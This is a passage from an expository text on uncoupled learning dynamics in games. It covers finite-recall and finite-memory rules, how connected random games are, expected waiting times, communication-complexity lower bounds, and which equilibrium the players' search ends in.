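Babichenko measures the extra memory more precisely by counting the states of each player's automaton. He shows that if the two players have m₁ and m₂ actions, m₁ states for the first and m₂ + 1 for the second are enough, but m₁ and m₂ are not. With ten actions each, 10 and 11 states are therefore enough, whereas a player who stores the last two profiles uses M² = 10,000.

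The lower bound uses the switching argument again. Suppose that each of a player's actions is a best reply to something. For each action, the automaton must have a state in which the player chooses that action and keeps it as long as it is a best reply. Otherwise the player could not settle at an equilibrium that required it. A player with exactly as many states as actions has only these states, so they repeat every best reply, just as a player with 1-recall must. Two such players never find (γ, γ) in the 3×3 game. An additional state allows one of them to experiment. In that state the player draws an action at random, whether or not it is a best reply, and then moves to a random state.

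With more players, the requirement doubles to 2m states for a player with m actions. Babichenko's proof that fewer states are not enough covers games with four or more players. If three of the players have two actions and fewer than four states each, then each has an action they can hold in only one state. Since there are only two actions, this must be the same action for at least two of the three. Babichenko gives those two players payoffs that make them content whenever they match. Once both are in their single holding states, they stay there while two other players play matching pennies, much as in Jaggard and colleagues' four-player game.

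These counts assume that the automata can move between states at random. If both the moves and the actions must be deterministic, on the order of m + n log n states are enough, where n is the number of players and m is the largest number of actions any player has. The players step through their own actions in loops whose lengths are different prime numbers. Because the lengths have no common factor, every combination of actions comes up in turn until the players stop at an equilibrium.

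### How often one-period rules fail

A single bad game is enough to prove Theorem 1. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, asked how common such games are. They draw an arrow from one profile to another if a single player can move between them by switching to a best reply that strictly improves their payoff. In a generic game, no arrow leaves a pure equilibrium, and every other profile has at least one arrow leaving it. A game is *connected* if it has a pure equilibrium and every pure equilibrium can be reached from every non-equilibrium profile by following arrows. The running example is connected. At AB, the row player can switch to B, which leads to BB, and the column player can switch to A, which leads to AA. BA also has arrows to both AA and BB.

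*Best-response play with inertia* is a very simple 1-recall rule that suits connected games. In each period, every player independently plays a best reply to the last profile with some fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1, and otherwise repeats their last action. At any step, there is a positive probability that any given player updates while all the others repeat. Play can therefore follow any path of arrows, and in a connected game some path leads from every profile to an equilibrium. Once there, every player's best reply is to stay. In the running example, if each player updates with probability 1/2, the probability that exactly one of them updates at AB is 1/2, and either player's move leads to an equilibrium.

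Play converges if the arrows lead from every profile to *some* equilibrium. Game theorists call this property weak acyclicity, and it is a weaker condition than connectedness.

Johnston and colleagues distinguish games only by how each player ranks the outcomes, which leaves a finite number of generic games of each size, and they give every game equal weight. For the arrows, this is the same as choosing each best reply at random, with every action equally likely to be the best for each player and each combination of the others' actions. If the number of actions per player is small compared with √(n/log n), where n is the number of players, then among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected is at most e⁻ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. The researchers also drew ten thousand games of each of various sizes, and nearly all were connected, even with few players and actions.

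The traps in Theorem 1 are rare because they need a set of neighbouring profiles at which only one player is dissatisfied. In a random game with n players and k actions each, a given profile has exactly one dissatisfied player with probability n(1 − 1/k)/kⁿ⁻¹. With three actions each, this probability is 22% for three players and about 0.03% for ten. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) also discusses groups of profiles that best-response play cannot leave, which Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza named best-response traps.

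The case is different when the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of unconnected games, again among generic games with a pure equilibrium, then tends to a positive constant, about 0.0132 for three players and 0.00002 for four.

These constants come from tracing the arrows backwards from an equilibrium. For each of the n players, arrows lead to the equilibrium from a line of profiles, which are all those that differ from it only in that player's action. If a profile on one of these lines is itself the best reply for another player, a further line leads to it. When there are many actions, each line leads back to n − 1 further lines on average. This is a branching process, like a family tree with random numbers of children, and a branch that starts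 from one line dies out with probability η, the smallest positive solution of η = e^((n−1)(η−1)). An equilibrium starts with n lines, so all its branches die out with probability p = ηⁿ. If they do, only a small part of the game leads to the equilibrium. Otherwise, play can almost always reach it from every profile that is not itself an equilibrium.

For three players η is about 0.203 and p about 0.0084. In a large random game, the number of easily reached equilibria and the number of hard-to-reach ones are approximately independent Poisson variables with means 1 − p and p. A game is connected if it has at least one equilibrium of the easy kind and none of the hard kind. Given that the game has a pure equilibrium, the probability of this is

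e⁻ᵖ(1 − e^(p−1)) / (1 − e⁻¹),

which is about 0.9868 for three players.

Best-response play with inertia does better than this figure suggests, because an unconnected game may have a second equilibrium that play can reach from everywhere. The same Poisson approximation implies that only about 0.5% of large three-player games with a pure equilibrium have no pure equilibrium that is easily reached. As the number of players grows, the share of connected games tends to one, however many actions the players have.

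Theorem 1 rules out a guarantee for every game, but a player who remembers one period will find an equilibrium in nearly all large generic games with three or more players, if games are weighted equally, as in the count above. Whether equal weighting is appropriate depends on the application. Congestion games, in which each player's costs depend on how many others use the same roads or links, are very rare under equal weighting, yet economists and engineers often study them. They are easy for best-response play, but other important classes might not be. The count also leaves out games with ties, such as Theorem 1's 3×3 game. Convergence may also be slow, since Johnston and colleagues expect best-response play with inertia to need exponential time.

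With two players, by contrast, the share of games that are connected tends to zero as the number of actions grows, and so does the share in which best-response play can reach some equilibrium from every profile. This is because each line leads back to only one further line on average, and a branching process with that average is certain to die out.

Yet Proposition 2's rule succeeds in every generic two-player game with a pure equilibrium, because dissatisfied players try all their actions, not only their best replies. In the previous section's example from Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, best-response play from Middle-Centre never reaches the only pure equilibrium, Top-Left. Under the rule, the dissatisfied column player at Middle-Centre draws Left with probability 1/3, even though Left gives a payoff of 0. At Middle-Left both players get 0 and both draw again, reaching Top-Left with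 probability 1/9.

Sometimes a milder form of experiment is enough. Johnston and colleagues cite a result by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza on two-player games in which players may switch to any action that improves their payoff, not just the best one. Among generic games that have a pure equilibrium, the share in which such moves can lead from every profile to a pure equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of actions grows. The Top-Left game is an exception.

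## What longer memory achieves when equilibria are mixed

The two-period procedure never settles in matching pennies, because the game has no pure equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell extend it to such games by having players look for a repeated block of profiles. The frequencies of a player's actions within the block count as a mixed action, so a player who showed heads in four periods out of ten counts as playing heads with probability 0.4.

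Players can reach only approximate equilibria this way. In a *Nash ε-equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own mixed action. The frequency of an action in a block of K periods is always a multiple of 1/K, and an equilibrium may need other probabilities. In the version of matching pennies that pays the row player 10 for two heads, the column player's equilibrium probability of heads is 2/13, which no block of ten periods can match. Hart and Mas-Colell remark that convergence to exact equilibria requires rules that depend on the date and have unbounded recall.

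### Repeating a block

Players remember the last 2K profiles. Let zᵢ be player i's frequencies over the last K periods, and z₋ᵢ those of the other players. The rule for player i is:

- If the last K profiles repeat the K before them in the same order, and zᵢ is within 2ε of a best reply to z₋ᵢ, continue the cycle by playing the action from K periods earlier.
- In every other case, draw an action uniformly at random.

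With K = 1 and no tolerance, this is the two-period procedure.

K must be large enough that shifting everyone's probabilities by up to 1/K changes no payoff by more than ε. Rounding an exact equilibrium to multiples of 1/K then gives a 2ε-equilibrium, so a suitable block always exists. If no payoff exceeds B in absolute value, any K that is at least B/ε times the total number of actions across all players is large enough. In matching pennies, B = 1 and the two players have four actions in total, so ε = 0.1 gives K = 40 and a recall of 80 periods.

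That length works for every game of this size with payoffs between −1 and 1. For matching pennies alone K = 2 will do, since each player's equilibrium probability is 1/2. If the tolerance 2ε is below 1, a block passes only if each player shows one head and one tail. In this possible run, the row player's coin comes first:

| Period | Profile | Last four profiles | What the players do next |
|---|---|---|---|
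| 1–4 | HT, TT, HT, TT | a repeated block | row fails the test and draws; column passes and shows tails |
| 5 | TT | no repetition | both draw |
| 6 | HH | no repetition | both draw |
| 7 | TT | no repetition | both draw |
| 8 | HH | a repeated block | both pass and continue the cycle |
| 9, 10, … | TT, HH, … | a repeated block | both continue for ever |

After period 4 the row player fails because the column player has shown only tails, so always showing tails would win every time. After period 8 both players have shown heads half the time, and both pass.

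The proof divides the states into the same four regions as before. Once the players have repeated a block that everyone accepts, they keep repeating it, so play now moves around a closed cycle of states instead of resting in one. From every other state, the players have a positive probability of drawing an acceptable block and then repeating it. Each player's long-run frequencies therefore converge, with probability one, to those of an approximate equilibrium (Proposition 4 of the 2006 paper).

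### Getting the cycles out of step

In the run above, the coins match in every period of the cycle, so the row player wins 1 from the column player each period, forever. The column player still passes the test, because the test uses each player's frequencies separately. No other mixed action would do better against someone who independently showed heads half the time, but the column player could win every period of this run by showing the opposite face from the row player's coin.

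With K = 2, one player must always win, because each player shows one head and one tail, so their coins match either both times or never. With longer blocks, whether one player always wins depends on chance. For K = 4, there are 36 blocks in which each player shows two heads and two tails. In 24 of them each player wins half the time, in six the row player always wins, and in six the column player always wins.

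Theorem 5 removes the synchronisation by letting each player delay their cycle at random. Players now remember 3K periods, enough for three repetitions of the block. Once everyone has passed the test, a player whose own actions have followed the cycle exactly either continues it or repeats their previous action, with equal probability. Repeating can put them one step behind. They then follow the cycle until the delay is more than 3K periods old, after which they may delay again. Remembering three repetitions lets everyone identify the underlying cycle even when it contains a delay, so the delays do not accumulate and distort the frequencies that the players test.

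Suppose both players follow the cycle HHTT and start at the same point, so the row player wins all four periods. If the column player falls one step behind, the row player wins two periods out of four, and if the column player falls two steps behind, the row player wins none. Because the players delay independently, the alignment keeps changing, and in the long run each player wins half the time. In general, the joint frequencies of the profiles converge to those of independent play at an approximate equilibrium.

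Individual actions remain predictable, however. An observer of a player's last 3K actions can predict the next one with certainty when a delay is visible in those actions, and can otherwise narrow it down to at most two. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, past actions would not help predict the next one.

### What finite recall cannot do

A stronger aim is for the players' mixed actions themselves to converge, so that they eventually choose with roughly equilibrium probabilities in every period. Theorem 6 shows that, for small enough ε, no uncoupled, stationary rule with finite recall can guarantee this in every game.

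The proof again compares two games, with one player having the same payoffs in both. The first is matching pennies. In the second, the column player receives 1 for showing heads and 0 for showing tails, whatever the row player does. The row player still wants to match, so the second game's only equilibrium is for both to show heads.

Suppose a rule with R-recall worked in both games. In matching pennies, both players would eventually show heads about half the time, so runs of R periods in which both show heads would keep occurring by chance. After such a run, the row player would still have to show heads with probability near 1/2. In the second game, both players would eventually show heads almost always, so such runs would be common, and after one the row player would have to show heads with probability near 1. But the row player has the same payoffs and remembers the same R periods in both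 games, so the two probabilities must be equal.

Longer recall makes the misleading runs rarer but does not rule them out. With R = 10, the probability that both players choose heads in every one of any given ten periods of equilibrium play in matching pennies is about one in a million.

### Recall and memory

A player with finite *recall* knows only the last R profiles, while one with finite *memory* uses a finite automaton that updates its state after each observed profile. Every R-recall rule is a finite-memory rule, but not the reverse. For example, a two-state automaton can record whether both players have ever played heads in the same period, whereas a player with R-recall loses that information after R further periods. Babichenko gives the example of remembering finitely many periods that need not be the most recent.

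This freedom is enough to overcome the limitation in Theorem 6. In Theorem 7, Hart and Mas-Colell let each player store 2K + 1 profiles and use two modes of behaviour.

In the first mode, players search for a repeated block as before, except that a player who fails the test must choose an action different from the one that would continue the cycle. A failed test therefore always breaks the cycle, so if the cycle continues for one more period, everyone knows that everyone passed. Players never learn that everyone passed under the two-period procedure.

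In the second mode, the players stop updating their memories. Each randomises in every later period, using the frequencies of their own actions in the stored block as probabilities. After the profiles TT, HH, TT, HH in matching pennies, both players pass and play TT. They then freeze their memories, and each tosses a fair coin in every later period. The row player no longer wins every period, and a chance run of double heads no longer affects play, because neither player uses recent play to choose an action.

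Unlike players who follow the two-period procedure, frozen players never test again, so if the payoffs change, they continue with the old probabilities. The automata must also start in the search mode, because players who began with a bad block already frozen would keep it.

A finite automaton suffices partly because finitely many blocks can approximate an equilibrium of every game within the payoff bound. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong construct a continuum of games over quantum states in which a player with finite memory cannot find the exact equilibrium every time. Their result assumes that the other player keeps playing a dominant strategy after first playing it.

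Theorem 7 also assumes that players see one another's actions. In *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, Babichenko (2012) studies players who see only their own actions and payoffs. No rule for such players guarantees that play converges almost surely to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, or even in almost every such game. However, Babichenko (2010), an earlier version of the same work, gives a finite-memory rule under which the players almost surely play a Nash ε-equilibrium from some time on. The results probably differ because these players need to experiment, which interrupts a pure equilibrium, whereas an ε-equilibrium can include experiments if they are rare enough.

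### A bias towards mixing

When several equilibria exist, the block search is more likely to find the more mixed ones. Random draws produce every block of K profiles with equal probability, but some frequencies arise from many more blocks than others. If a player uses r actions k₁, …, kᵣ times, the number of possible orders is K!/(k₁!⋯kᵣ!). This number is 1 for a player who always chooses the same action, and largest when all actions are equally common.

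In the running example with K = 10, only one block consists entirely of AA and only one entirely of BB. At the mixed equilibrium each player chooses A in four periods out of ten, which can be done in 210 orders, so 210² = 44,100 blocks match it. If the tolerance is below 1.5, no other blocks pass. The search is therefore far more likely to end at the mixed equilibrium than at AA or BB. Under Theorem 7's rule, each player's expected payoff at the mixed equilibrium is 34, compared with 40 at AA and 50 at BB.

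The search still works only if players are free to make bad moves. Hart and Mas-Colell illustrate this with Jordan's game from the 2003 theorem, in which three players in a circle each want to differ from the next, with all parameters equal to 1. Each player has two actions, 1 and 2, so if players can't choose the currently worst action, they can only play the best reply to the last profile. Starting from 112, play goes through 212, 211, 221, 121 and 122 and back to 112. Each player uses both actions equally often, but nobody randomises, and 111 and 222 never occur. At the equilibrium, those two profiles would together occur in a quarter of all periods.

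### Extra variables without random search

The 2003 impossibility theorem for deterministic players also depends on how much they can store, because only their current mixed actions evolve over time. Hart and Mas-Colell noted at the time that this restricts how far the past can influence play. In *higher-order* dynamics, each player also updates private auxiliary variables. For instance, a player can keep a smoothed record z of the payoffs p that their actions currently offer, and change it at rate λ(p − z). For large λ, this rate approximates how fast p is changing. The player can therefore add γλ(p − z) to p to forecast payoffs γ units of time ahead, and respond to that forecast.

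Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan showed in 2005 that such forecasts can lead players to the equilibrium of Jordan's game. The auxiliary variables add diagonal entries to the Jacobian, and these entries can be negative, whereas all the diagonal entries in the 2003 proof were zero.

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) generalised this to games whose payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions. It proved that for every isolated equilibrium in which all players use all their actions, some higher-order uncoupled dynamics converge to it from nearby starting points. These dynamics still work after a small change in the payoffs. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) extended the result to finite games in general, under a regularity condition that almost all games satisfy.

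These dynamics reach an exact equilibrium without random search, but the guarantee is much narrower than Theorem 7's because play must start close to the equilibrium and the dynamics must suit the game. Hart and Mas-Colell's automata use one rule for all games within a payoff bound and find an approximate equilibrium with probability one from any starting point in the search mode.

Fitting the dynamics to the game is hard to avoid. In gradient play, players move towards higher payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma (2023) show that for any linear higher-order version of gradient play that is stable in Jordan's game, multiplying one player's payoffs by a suitable positive constant makes the equilibrium unstable, even though this changes no best reply. In one of their examples, play converges with the original payoffs but not when the constant is 5 or 0.1.

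Their 2026 paper gives a pair of four-player games in which no single higher-order dynamics of a broad class can stabilize the mixed equilibrium of both. The games use the same payoff matrices, but in one each player's payoff depends on the next player around a circle, and in the other the players form two pairs. The two Jacobians at the mixed equilibrium differ by an odd number of column swaps, so their determinants have opposite signs, whereas stability in both games would require the same sign.

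Stabilising some mixed equilibria also requires strange behaviour. In a two-player coordination game such as the running example, the mixed equilibrium can be stabilised only if at least one player's auxiliary variables are unstable on their own. In Toonsi and Shamma's simulation, a player with such variables faced constant payoffs of 0 and 1 for their two actions, and ended up choosing the action that paid 0. Toonsi and Shamma present the dynamics as evidence that uncoupledness alone does not prevent convergence to mixed equilibria, not as a model of how people learn or a recommended method of computation.

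## How long the search takes and which equilibrium it ends in

In any game that has a pure Nash equilibrium, the two-period procedure is certain to end, but its convergence proof gives only a loose upper bound on how long that takes. In the running example, the players lock in within any three periods with probability at least 1/32, so they need at most 96 periods on average. Hart and Mas-Colell give no closer figure, but a short calculation that is not in their paper shows that the average is 10.

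### The expected wait

Suppose that every player draws at random in every period until the players lock in. This simplifies the rule slightly, because best-replying players actually hold still when a non-equilibrium has just repeated. Let the game have M profiles, of which e are pure equilibria. Let W be the expected number of further periods when the last profile was not an equilibrium. Let V be the expected number when the last profile was an equilibrium and the one before it was different. Then

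W = 1 + ((M − e)/M) W + (e/M) V

V = 1 + ((M − e)/M) W + ((e − 1)/M) V

Each line adds the coming period to the expected time remaining after each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. The second line has e − 1 in place of e because drawing the same equilibrium again ends the search.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives W − V = V/M. Rearranging the first line gives W − V = M/e. So V = M²/e, and

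W = M(M + 1)/e.

Players who are just starting also wait W periods on average, counting the period in which the equilibrium comes up for the second time in a row. In the running example M = 4 and e = 2, so W = 10 and V = 8. A first visit to an equilibrium therefore shortens the expected wait by only two periods.

The search takes roughly M² periods because the players must reach an equilibrium by chance and then repeat it by chance. They reach one about once every M/e periods but repeat it with probability only 1/M, so they need about M separate visits.

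A game with ten players, two actions each and one equilibrium has M = 1,024 action profiles, and the average wait is 1,049,600 periods, or 12 days at one period per second. With twenty players, the average wait is about 1.1 trillion periods, or about 35,000 years. In large games the wait roughly follows a geometric distribution, so about one run in twenty takes more than three times the average.

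### What holding still changes

The figure for the running example is exact because neither player is best-replying at AB or BA, so neither ever holds still there. In other games, holding still can shorten or lengthen the search.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. The formula gives an average of 20 periods, but the exact average is about 17. The search is shorter because when one player has cooperated and the other has defected for two periods in a row, the defector keeps defecting while the cooperator picks an action at random. Half the time, this takes them straight to the equilibrium.

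The opposite happens in the 3×3 game from Theorem 1. After a non-equilibrium repeats, holding still keeps the players from moving straight to (γ, γ), as it does with one period of memory. The formula gives 90 periods, but the exact average is about 103.

These effects shrink in larger games, because the chance that a given period repeats the last profile is only about 1/M. With ten two-action players and one equilibrium, holding still can shorten the average wait by at most about 6% or lengthen it by well under 1%.

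### What every uncoupled procedure needs

Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, proved that no uncoupled rule can avoid waits that grow exponentially with the number of players in the worst case. The full version of their work is *How Long to Equilibrium* (2010).

This analysis treats the players' actions as messages. Players may encode information in their actions however they like, have unlimited memory and computing power, and need not care about their payoffs along the way. The question is how many bits they must exchange before each can name their own action in a pure equilibrium, or before all can declare that the game has none. If each of the n players has two actions, they can exchange at most n bits per period.

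Theorem 3 of the 2007 paper puts the worst case at the order of 2ⁿ bits, and therefore at the order of 2ⁿ/n periods. The proof divides the players into two halves and gives each half a private set of profiles:

- When the current profile is in their half's set, players receive 2.
- Otherwise they receive 0, except that two members of the half play matching pennies against each other, and the winner receives 1.

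A profile in both sets is an equilibrium, because every player receives the maximum payoff. If a profile is missing from one half's set, the player losing that half's matching pennies game can gain by switching. The pure equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles in both sets.

Determining whether such an equilibrium exists amounts to checking whether two privately held sets overlap. In the worst case, this requires communicating as many bits as there are possible members, which is 2ⁿ for n players. With ten players, that is 1,024 bits, which takes at least 103 periods.

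The two-period procedure does not detect when a game has no pure equilibrium, but this makes its task only slightly easier. Players with a fast rule for games that have a pure equilibrium could run it for its guaranteed time in any game, then each use one bit to report whether they were best-replying. If any player was not, the game would have no pure equilibrium.

Theorem 3 is stated for deterministic procedures, and Hart and Mansour report similar results for random ones. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that a communication protocol can simulate any uncoupled rule by announcing each player's action, so random play fits the same framework.

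### Games where improvement always ends

In some games, players who move one at a time, each improving their own payoff, always stop at a pure equilibrium. Even for games of this kind with four actions per player, Hart and Mansour's Theorem 4 gives a lower bound of the order of 2^(n/2) bits.

Earlier hardness results left open the case of *exact potential games*, which include congestion games. In these games, a single function of the action profile changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player moves. Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan showed in *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) that with 2n players and two actions each, finding a pure equilibrium takes at least 2^(cn) bits of communication for some constant c > 0, even if the players may randomise. Yet the players need little communication to find out whether a game is an exact potential game, and they can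 check a proposed equilibrium with one bit each.

Finding an equilibrium can still require a lot of communication when mixed equilibria are allowed. For potential games with n two-action players, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, proved a lower bound on communication of 2 to a power proportional to √n. The best known procedures need 2 to a power proportional to n, so the amount required is still uncertain.

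Accepting an approximate equilibrium does help in potential games. If each player tolerates missing a gain of up to ε, best-response moves reach such an equilibrium in on the order of n/ε steps. In general games, accepting an approximate equilibrium does not help. Hart and Mansour could not settle that case, because their proofs rely on games without pure equilibria or with mixed equilibria that take many bits to describe, whereas approximate equilibria always exist and have short descriptions. Babichenko and Rubinstein's earlier paper, *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), gave a lower bound that is exponential in the number of players for approximate equilibria as well.

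### Correlated equilibria and efficient outcomes

Hart and Mas-Colell suspected in 2006 that Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria, where a shared signal can coordinate the players, might differ in how quickly players can reach them. Hart and Mansour confirmed this. Their procedure finds a correlated equilibrium for n two-action players, whose payoffs are integers of at most u bits, using communication polynomial in n and u.

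All the players privately run the same algorithm, due to Christos Papadimitriou. At each step, it produces a mixed action for each player. Each player then computes their own expected payoff from these mixed actions, which nobody else can do, and announces it. The number of steps and the length of each announcement are both polynomial.

Players can find a correlated equilibrium without exponential communication, even though each payoff function has 2ⁿ entries in a game with n two-action players. The size of the payoff functions therefore can't by itself explain why finding a Nash equilibrium takes more communication. Hart and Mansour suggest one possible reason: a correlated equilibrium solves a finite list of linear inequalities, while a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of a nonlinear function.

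Players might also seek a good outcome instead of an equilibrium. In *How long to Pareto efficiency*, Babichenko (2014) considers outcomes that are Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, and individually rational, meaning everyone gets at least what they could secure alone. In the worst case, uncoupled rules also need exponentially many periods to reach these outcomes. Without the individual rationality requirement, player 1 in a game without ties could simply announce their favourite profile, which is efficient because any change would hurt player 1. Babichenko also gives a tight bound on the number of periods needed to reach a welfare-maximizing outcome.

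### How much of the delay belongs to the two-period procedure

The two-period procedure's design causes some of its slowness. If players with two actions each could agree on a numbered list of all M profiles and a common clock, they could consider one profile per period and use their actions to vote on whether they would be best-replying in it. They would finish within M periods. Talebi's rule, in which players draw actions at random in odd periods and vote in even ones, needs 2M/e periods on average, where e is the number of pure equilibria.

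Jaggard and colleagues' deterministic rule spends at most about three periods on each profile. Here is how these compare when each player has two actions and there is one equilibrium:

| | Ten players | Twenty players |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the worst case, for deterministic procedures that also report when no equilibrium exists | 103 | 52,429 |
| Voting through a fixed list, at most | 1,024 | 1.05 million |
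| Talebi's draw-and-vote rule, on average | 2,048 | 2.1 million |
| Jaggard and colleagues' three-period rule, at most | about 3,100 | about 3.1 million |
| Two-period procedure, on average | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion |

The values in the first four rows grow roughly in proportion to M, apart from the division by n in the lower bound, while the value in the last row grows like M². The extra factor of M arises because the test starts only when a profile repeats by chance, so players usually leave an equilibrium after first reaching it and have to find it again. Players who follow Talebi's rule or Jaggard and colleagues' rule keep each profile until they have tested it.

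So at one period per second, a different rule could cut the wait for ten players from days to under an hour. It could not make the wait manageable for a hundred players in the worst case, since 2¹⁰⁰/100 is about 10²⁸ periods. For this reason, some theorists doubt that exhaustive search can explain how people reach equilibrium. In *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018), Göös and Rubinstein call it implausible, along with the idea that players agree on an equilibrium in advance.

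### Waiting times in random games

The lower bounds concern the hardest games, and a typical game might be easier. Hart and Mansour also studied random two-action games, in which a fair coin decides each player's better action against each combination of the others' actions. They proved that the expected communication is still on the order of 2ⁿ bits. However, the proof depends on how hard it is to agree that a game has no pure equilibrium, and about 37% of large random games have none. The result therefore does not apply to rules that only have to find an equilibrium when there is one.

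The two-period procedure's wait is inversely proportional to e, so in a random game of a given size it depends mainly on how many pure equilibria the game has. In large random games without ties, that number approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean one. About 58% of the games with at least one pure equilibrium have exactly one. The average of M²/e over games with at least one is about 0.77M², so the wait in typical games without ties is hardly shorter than the figures above.

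Ties between payoffs can greatly shorten the search because they increase the number of pure equilibria. *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) considers games with n two-action players and independent random payoffs, where any two payoffs are equal with probability α. Such games have about (1 + α)ⁿ pure equilibria. If every payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability, α = 1/2, and a ten-player game has about 58 equilibria. The two-period procedure then takes about 18,000 periods instead of a million. For twenty players it takes about 330 million instead of 1.1 trillion. The time still grows exponentially with the number of players.

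Collevecchio and colleagues study players who move one at a time, in random order, whenever they can improve their payoff. They prove that for every α strictly between 0 and 1, the probability that the players reach a pure equilibrium before falling into a trap tends to one as the number of players grows. In their simulations with 15 players, the search was shorter when ties were more common. They are still working on how long the search takes in general.

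### Which equilibrium the players reach

When every player draws uniformly, all profiles are equally likely, so the search is equally likely to end in any pure equilibrium. In the running example, the players lock in at AA or BB with probability 1/2 each. Their expected payoff after that is 45, although both would get 50 at BB.

A first visit to BB makes the players only slightly more likely to end there. They then have a 1/4 chance of repeating BB, a 1/4 chance of moving to AA, and a 1/2 chance of moving to a profile from which they are again equally likely to end at AA or BB. If r is their probability of ending at BB after this first visit, then r = 1/4 + (1 − r)/4 + 1/4, so r = 3/5.

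Raising the payoffs at BB from 50 to 5,000 would change none of this, because the players use their payoffs only to check for best replies, which would stay the same. AA is the risk-dominant equilibrium, but that makes no difference either.

In other games, players keeping their current actions can make the search more likely to end in one equilibrium than another. In one such game, three hunters each choose stag or hare. Hare always gives a payoff of 40. Stag gives 50 if all three choose it and 0 otherwise. The two pure equilibria are all-stag and all-hare.

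| Number choosing stag | Who is dissatisfied | What happens after the profile repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody | play stays there for ever |
| 1 | the one choosing stag | that hunter draws, and sooner or later moves to hare |
| 2 | everybody | all three draw |
| 3 | nobody | play stays there for ever |

In the second row, the two hare hunters keep their actions, so the next profile to appear is always all-hare. No profile leads to all-stag in this way, so all-hare gets a third more visits than all-stag. The search ends at all-hare with probability 4/7, although all-stag pays everyone more.

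The search can also be more likely to end in the better equilibrium. Suppose choosing stag yields 50 whenever at least two hunters choose it. When exactly two do, the hare hunter is the only dissatisfied player. The probabilities are then reversed, and the search ends in all-stag with probability 4/7. Each equilibrium has the same payoffs in both versions of the game, and only the best replies elsewhere differ.

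Ties can make one equilibrium more likely than another even with two players and two actions each. If the column player in the running example gets 50 at BA as well as at BB, they keep playing A when BA repeats, and the row player eventually moves to A. As a result, the search ends at AA with probability 6/11.

The bias toward one equilibrium shrinks as the game grows, as does the effect on waiting times. With ten hunters who must all choose stag for the hunt to succeed, the search ends in all-hare about 52% of the time.

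Players can shift the odds much more by drawing some actions more often than others. As long as everybody keeps drawing until the players lock in, an equilibrium that comes up with probability q in a joint draw has weight q²/(1 + q). The search ends at that equilibrium with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and the expected number of periods is one divided by the total weight. If both players in the running example draw B with probability 0.9, the search ends at BB with probability 99.97% and takes fewer than three periods on average.

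An uncoupled rule permits this because players may base their drawing probabilities on their own payoffs. It works here because both players prefer the same profile. If the column player's payoff at BA rises to 60, AA is the only equilibrium, and the same drawing probabilities raise the average wait from about 20 periods to more than 10,000. Other rules favour efficient equilibria by changing the test or by letting players keep experimenting.

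With uniform draws, the search ends sooner when the game has more equilibria, but it is less likely to end at any particular one. In the random game with ten players and about 58 equilibria, it has about a 1 in 58 chance of ending at the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

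## Changing the test to reach the efficient equilibrium in common-interest games

In the running example, the two-period procedure is as likely to stop at AA as at BB, because the players check only whether they could gain by moving alone. Schipper changes the check so that players stop only when they receive their own highest payoff. In common-interest games, this guarantees that they end at an efficient equilibrium.

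### Common-interest games

A *common-interest game* has one payoff profile that is strictly better for every player than all the others. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, defined the class for two players, but the definition works for any number. The running example is a common-interest game because both players get 50 at BB and less everywhere else. The players can still disagree about the other profiles, as they do here about AB and BA, where the row player prefers AB and the column player prefers BA.

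In a common-interest game, one profile must give every player a strictly higher payoff than any other profile does. If all three hunters must choose stag for the hunt to succeed, each gets 50 only when all of them choose stag, so the hunters have common interests. If two are enough, those two get 50 whether or not the third joins them, so the game is not a common-interest game.

Common interests do not rule out bad equilibria. In Aumann and Sorin's simplest example, both players get 2 at one profile, 1 at another, and 0 if they fail to match. The profile with payoff 1 is an equilibrium, and so is playing it in every period of the repeated game. To exclude such outcomes, Aumann and Sorin assume that each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton with bounded recall. If the game lasts long enough, every pure equilibrium of the repeated game then gives both players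 close to their best payoff. This is because a player in a bad equilibrium could imitate an automaton that always plays its part of the best profile, and the other player would learn to respond with theirs. Bounded recall makes it safe to experiment in order to learn this, because the automaton cannot punish an old experiment forever.

In a common-interest game, each of Schipper's players can recognise an efficient equilibrium alone, without reasoning about the others in this way. If a player receives their highest payoff, the payoff profile must be the best one, since every other payoff profile gives that player strictly less. Everyone else is therefore receiving their highest payoff too. Nobody can gain by moving, so the action profile is an equilibrium, and it is efficient because no profile gives anyone more.

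### The modified rule and its proof

Schipper's rule differs from the two-period procedure only in the test:

| | Two-period procedure | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|
| **When players test** | the last two profiles are the same | the last two profiles are the same |
| **A player passes if** | their action is a best reply | their action is a best reply and they received their highest payoff in the game |
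| **A player who passes** | repeats the action | repeats the action |
| **In every other case** | the player draws uniformly | the player draws uniformly |
| **After AA twice in the example** | both repeat for ever | both draw |
| **After BB twice in the example** | both repeat for ever | both repeat for ever |

The best-reply condition is redundant because no other action can give a player more than their highest payoff. In a 2021 revision, Schipper keeps the rule and its proof unchanged and adds that the rule is stationary and has finite recall.

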